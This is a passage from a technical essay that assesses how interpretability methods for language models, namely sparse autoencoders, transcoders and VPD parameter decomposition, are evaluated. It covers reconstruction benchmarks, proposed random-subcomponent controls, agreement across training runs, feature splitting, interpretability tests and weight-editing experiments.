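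Two benchmarks had a more serious problem than noise, because their scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made an SAE worse. This happened when the tests deleted 500 latents. The first benchmark, spurious correlation removal, trains a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender, and measures how much deleting latents corrects it. The second, targeted probe perturbation, deletes the latents that matter most for recognising one concept and checks that classifiers for related concepts still work.

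The problem also appeared in artificial data. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, but spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. He recommends that researchers stop using both benchmarks. Scores from the older style of probing tracked how closely the latents matched the true features reasonably well, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.87. But they hardly separated the better SAEs. When the probes used 16 latents to detect a single feature, nearly all of these SAEs scored above 0.99, although their match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

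Chanin believes better benchmarks are possible, mainly with more datasets and more careful testing. Reconstruction scores have low noise, but they can still consistently favor an SAE with the wrong features. Chanin's summary, however, rates reconstruction's agreement with the known features as high, which fits the ordering in Korznikov and colleagues' table.

### The missing controls for parameter decomposition

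None of the papers cited here reports the same controls for parameter decomposition. SPD's results on toy networks show that the method can find correct parts, but they don't show how well wrong parts would score on a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues' run without the adversarial loss is the closest to such a control, but they still trained its subcomponents in the normal way.

The most useful control would be a decomposition with random subcomponents. Researchers could fix each subcomponent's input direction at random, then train everything else as usual, including the network that predicts causal importance. Such a decomposition could still meet the requirement that the subcomponents add up to the model's weights. For an attention matrix with 768 inputs, 1,024 random directions will almost certainly span the whole input space, so some set of output directions makes the sum exact.

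The random decomposition should have the same number of subcomponents and the same training losses as the original. Its directions should stay completely fixed, because the soft-frozen SAEs show how much a decomposition might learn when its directions can move even slightly. Researchers could then compare the two decompositions at the published L0 of about 205, under both rounded and adversarial masks.

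If the random subcomponents scored about as well, the published scores would provide almost no evidence for the learned ones. The likely explanation would be that the predictor can select a useful combination from almost any set of subcomponents. If the random subcomponents scored well with rounded masks but far worse under attack, that would strongly support Bushnaq and colleagues' view that the usual test is too weak.

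The random version might also need thousands of active subcomponents to reach the same loss, which seems the most likely result. The argument from sparsity currently depends on the assumption that arbitrary ways of dividing the weights need many active subcomponents, and this result would confirm it. The published decomposition could still be wrong in a less arbitrary way, such as by splitting general mechanisms into narrow pieces.

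A second control would be to apply VPD to a transformer with random weights. CE loss would be uninformative, as it was for SAEs, so researchers would have to use KL divergence. KL divergence could also mislead, because an untrained model often gives all tokens nearly equal probabilities, so removing parts of it changes its output very little. It would be better to randomise the weights at their trained scale, as Heap and colleagues did, and to compare each KL divergence with the KL divergence from removing every subcomponent.

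If the random transformer needed far more active subcomponents than the trained one, the sparsity of the published decomposition would probably result from what the model learned. If both decompositions were equally sparse, the sparsity could come from the text or the architecture. Each decomposition might still describe its network accurately, but an L0 of 205 would no longer be a reason to think that the published subcomponents are learned mechanisms.

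## Whether other checks agree with reconstruction

Besides measuring the loss, researchers can retrain a decomposition to see whether the same parts come back, or train it with more capacity to see whether the parts split. They can also check whether people can make sense of the parts and whether changing one alters the model's behaviour as expected. Each of these checks can reveal faults that the loss doesn't, and the method with the lowest loss doesn't always do best on them.

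### Training a second time

Two runs of the same method can reach the same loss but learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting values. Because latents have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose matched them one-to-one between two SAEs, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

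Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on one MLP of a 160-million-parameter model, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an eight-billion-parameter model, shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding latents reduced it. Across nine SAEs trained on the smaller model, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

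Reconstruction also levels off much earlier in training than the features do, so anyone watching only the loss could stop training while nearly all the latents are still changing. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave a fraction of loss recovered close to that of the full run. But for one type of SAE, only 2.2% of the latents at 5 million tokens matched the full run's by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, rising to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million.

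Latents that reappear across training runs tend to matter more for reconstruction, and those that fail to reappear may not matter much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent's decoder direction reappeared. Most latents were stable, reappearing in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none. They then deleted latents from each group, taking four unstable latents for every stable one because the unstable ones are active less often. Deleting the stable latents still reduced explained variance and raised the model's next-token loss far more.

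The unstable directions changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space each time, so they were less arbitrary than they looked. The identity matrix in the toy network can likewise be built from many different sets of directions. A plane can be real and reproducible even if no particular pair of directions within it is. In such cases, it is reasonable to claim that the model uses the plane, but listing single latents would overstate the evidence.

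### Agreement between VPD runs

Bushnaq and colleagues used a more lenient measure for VPD. They matched each part in one run to the most similar part in a run with a different random seed, then averaged these similarities. Two parts in the first run could share the same match.

| Parts compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Transcoders, trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.61 |
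| VPD, input directions (V) | 0.52 |
| VPD, output directions (U) | 0.48 |
| Transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD before training, U or V alone | 0.13 |
| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |

The rows for whole subcomponents use a stricter scale, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their U vectors multiplied by that of their V vectors. A pair that scores 0.7 on each scores only 0.49 overall. A score of 0.28 is low, but it is more than twenty times the score before training, so VPD does find some of the same structure each time.

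An average makes it hard to tell how many subcomponents are reproducible. If 40% of the output directions matched perfectly and the rest were no closer than untrained ones, the average would be about 0.48. It could also be 0.48 if every direction had a mediocre match and none was reproduced. Researchers could keep the reproducible subcomponents and treat the others with suspicion in the first case, but they would have none to keep in the second.

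In the table, the methods rank in the opposite order from their ranking on CE degradation, where transcoders trained on the final output did best under their own protocol and those trained on activations did worst. The activation-trained transcoders' agreement is probably high because matching every layer's activations constrains a method much more than matching the output alone, which many different internal routes can produce. But some of the extra agreement may concern things that don't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a perfect reconstruction of the activations would include interference from superposition that doesn't affect the model's performance.

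They are unsure how much weight to give these similarities. Neural networks may be easy to train because many different settings of the weights work well, and there may likewise be many equally good decompositions instead of one correct list. That position is coherent, but if equally good decompositions contain different subcomponents, a finding about one subcomponent may apply only to one training run, so researchers should check that it holds in another.

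### Agreement for the wrong reason

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into perpendicular rank-one pieces. Unless some singular values are tied, it gives the same pieces every time, so it would get a perfect score for agreement between runs, even though it ignores what the model does with the pieces. Any method with strong enough built-in constraints will give consistent results, whether or not those constraints suit the network.

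A shared starting point can have the same effect. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same random seed. They suspect that an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma models depended on this choice. Others had proposed archetypal SAEs for their stability, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, attribute that stability to a starting procedure that all the runs shared.

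The same problem may affect some of Ghosh and colleagues' results. They report that even with 5 million tokens, matching latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, and they interpret this as a sign that recognisable counterparts emerge early. But in two of their three printed examples, from another SAE on the same model, the partners have the same position in both dictionaries, such as latent 2,782 with latent 2,782. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random values. The two latents numbered 2,782 have a similarity below 0.2 and unrelated descriptions, one concerning the word "average" and the other mathematical formatting, so they may share little beyond their starting values.

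Brzozowski and Chung's own method shows how a preference can raise agreement. If a single latent with encoder direction e and decoder direction d is to reproduce an activation x exactly, then

x = (e · x)d

Taking the dot product of both sides with e gives e · x = (e · x)(e · d), so e · d must equal 1. Brzozowski and Chung impose this condition on every latent throughout training. SAEs trained from different seeds then agreed more closely and generally reconstructed better. The improvement in reconstruction suggests that the condition is sensible. But the condition also rules out many dictionaries in advance, which would tend to raise agreement even if those dictionaries were just as good.

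Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret than agreement. If a model has one complete list of parts, two runs that produce different lists can't both have found all of it, though each may have found some. Agreement is persuasive mainly when the runs had a real chance to differ, with independent starting values and preferably different methods.

### Giving the method more room

SAEs given a larger dictionary tend to use the extra latents, whereas a method that finds a fixed set of parts should leave them unused once the set is complete. Some of the new latents are narrower versions of old ones, which is called feature splitting. In one early example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three latents for different kinds of base64 characters.

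In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues looked for a way to distinguish splitting from real discoveries. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent had supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. On GPT-2, latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and more similar ones tended to increase it.

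Some latents in the larger SAEs carried information that the smaller SAEs lacked, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Others were similar to latents in the smaller SAEs. When Leask and colleagues replaced groups of similar latents in the smaller SAE with the larger SAE's versions, the average error and L0 both fell. A researcher with only those two numbers would therefore prefer the larger dictionary in every case, and could not tell whether it had added a missing concept or divided an old one more finely.

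Some of the larger SAE's latents each resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, which suggests that they were combinations. Pressure for sparsity can favor combinations, such as one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square". To test for this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that making an SAE larger is unlikely to produce a complete set of indivisible units, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

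Bushnaq and colleagues ran the corresponding test on VPD, with half, one, two and four times the capacity of the main decomposition. The number of subcomponents active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed either, so VPD had not kept the count down by giving up accuracy. The number of active transcoder latents, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. (The main decomposition has 9,972 live subcomponents by a similar criterion. The sweep may have counted only those in the MLPs, which would be the natural comparison with transcoders.)

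This is some of the best evidence for VPD. One of its training losses rewards breaking a general mechanism into narrower pieces, which could make the count grow. The requirement to tolerate every combination of masks seems to prevent this, as Bushnaq and colleagues had predicted. They report the same pattern in toy models where they knew the right parts.

The number of subcomponents can stay steady even if the subcomponents themselves change. Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for matches between sizes, counting two parts as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In a transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57.0% of the latents had more than one match in a transcoder eight times as large. For VPD, the figure was only 2.7% with the same eightfold increase in capacity.

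The transcoder figure is good evidence of splitting, but the VPD figure is ambiguous. Even between two VPD runs that differ only in their seed, the best match for an output direction has an average similarity of 0.48, which is below the threshold. Many subcomponents may therefore have had no match in the larger decomposition, let alone several. Bushnaq and colleagues note that similarity between the VPD runs of different sizes was low. The fraction of subcomponents with exactly one match would settle whether VPD finds the same parts at every size (if the fraction is high) or finds about 7,000 parts each time but not the same ones (if it is low).

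### Whether the parts make sense

The loss can be low even if no one understands the parts. To measure how coherent the parts are, Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection. They gave a language model five passages, four in which a given part is active and one in which it isn't, and asked it to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The task is easier if the four passages have something obvious in common.

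For VPD, a subcomponent counted as "active" if its causal importance was above some threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 drastically improved VPD's scores, making them competitive with those of transcoders trained on activations and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the threshold by noting that removing the subcomponents with importances below 0.1 barely affects the loss.

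That is a fair reason to ignore weak importances, but it makes the comparison with transcoders less clear. Many weak transcoder activations may also be dispensable, and filtering those out might improve the transcoders' scores as well. The test also says as much about the predictor network, which decides when each subcomponent counts as needed, as about the subcomponents themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues define a second measure that depends only on the subcomponent and its input:

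activation = ‖U‖ × (Vᵀx)

They find that subcomponents also respond to coherent categories of text when measured by their activation, but the intruder test used causal importance. Repeating the test with the activation would show how much of the coherence comes from the weights themselves.

Latents that are easy to explain don't always appear in other training runs. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by many SAEs had better explanations on average, but many that appeared in only one SAE were also easy to explain. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its closest match in a second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Interpretability scores have also been high for SAEs trained on transformers with random weights.

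Intruder detection and most automated descriptions start from passages where a part is active, so they reveal little about where it should have been active but wasn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for these misses by giving a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asking for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that also activate it. For example, a latent for watermelons should respond to a new sentence about a watermelon-eating contest. The test needs no written description of the latent, so a vague description can't distort the result.

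In an SAE with a million latents on Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the latents tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages that a language model wrote to imitate the originals, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations can explain only a small part of these failures. Human judges who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the imitations that the latents didn't respond to as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

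Reconstruction can miss this fault because another latent may make up for the missing activation, as the "pig" latent does for the "mammal" latent in feature absorption. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider, although wider SAEs generally reconstruct better. This comparison is weakened somewhat by their filtering, which excluded rare latents and those that needed a long context. It removed 51% of the latents they sampled from a 65,000-latent SAE and 79% from one with a million. The trend therefore applies only to the fairly simple latents that remained, and the excluded ones might behave differently.

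### Changing the model

None of these tests measures how a part affects the model's output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that labels based on the text that activates a latent capture only a correlation. They multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that produces the logits to find the tokens the latent should promote. Then they delete the latent and check whether the logit of its top token changes.

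In Gemma-2-9B and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the effect was larger than for a comparison latent in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. But Liu and Deng tested only latents that pointed towards a coherent group of tokens, which made up only about a quarter of Gemma's latents. Some of the others may affect which tokens the next attention layer attends to, and a list of promoted words would not show this. In the later layers, the result also follows almost directly from the arithmetic, since removing a vector that points towards a word should lower that word's logit.

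VPD offers a similar test on the original weights, without a replacement network. In the bracket example, the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the two MLP subcomponents with the strongest direct effect on that prediction. Removing one lowered the probability to 0.158, removing the other to 0.243, and removing both to 0.046. The model shifted towards other closing symbols, such as ")", so it could evidently still predict that something would close but was less able to determine which symbol would close it. A rise in loss alone would have shown that the subcomponents mattered, but not that they helped choose the type of bracket.

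A more demanding test is to give a part a new job. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that a colon opening an emoticon would be followed by "o". The edit had to leave ordinary colons alone, so simply promoting "o" after every colon would not do. They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and rarely to anything else, including the same character in other contexts. They chose one, kept its input direction V and replaced its output direction U:

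W′ = W − (U + αd)Vᵀ

Here d is the unit vector along the output direction for "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's response, Vᵀx, is negative on emoticons, so the two negatives cancel and the edit raises the logit for "o".

For comparison, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They trained one adapter on 10 examples and another on 947, rewarding "o" in the right place and penalising changes to the surrounding predictions. They measured side effects as the KL divergence from the unedited model, separately on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on general text.

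The adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit near emoticons but more in general text. The adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the investigation as very preliminary and the example as "cherry picked", because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They suggest that hand edits may be useful where labeled training data is scarce or where someone needs to understand the edit.

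LoRA's better result doesn't count heavily against the decomposition, because an optimiser with plenty of examples should beat the first edit a person tries, and a correct account of a mechanism need not be the most efficient way to change it. Bushnaq and colleagues based their edit on what they had understood about one subcomponent, and it worked. Reconstruction tests don't provide this kind of evidence, because their masks only scale a subcomponent down, whereas this edit made it do something the model had never done.

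The edit tested only whether V picks out emoticons, because it discarded the subcomponent's output direction. A simple classifier trained to recognise the start of an emoticon might have supplied an equally good direction. Comparing the two would show whether the decomposition has any advantage over the classifier.

The choice of test tokens also favors the subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues measured success on tokens where this subcomponent was active, and used its causal importance to select the training examples for LoRA. If it fails to activate on some emoticons, as some readable SAE latents fail to activate on passages where they should, the test would not count those failures. This is a real possibility because five other subcomponents also respond to emoticons. Testing on emoticons labeled independently of the decomposition would reveal any such failures. Repeating the edit on a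 second VPD run would show whether an equivalent subcomponent exists there, which is far from certain because the average similarity between runs is 0.28.
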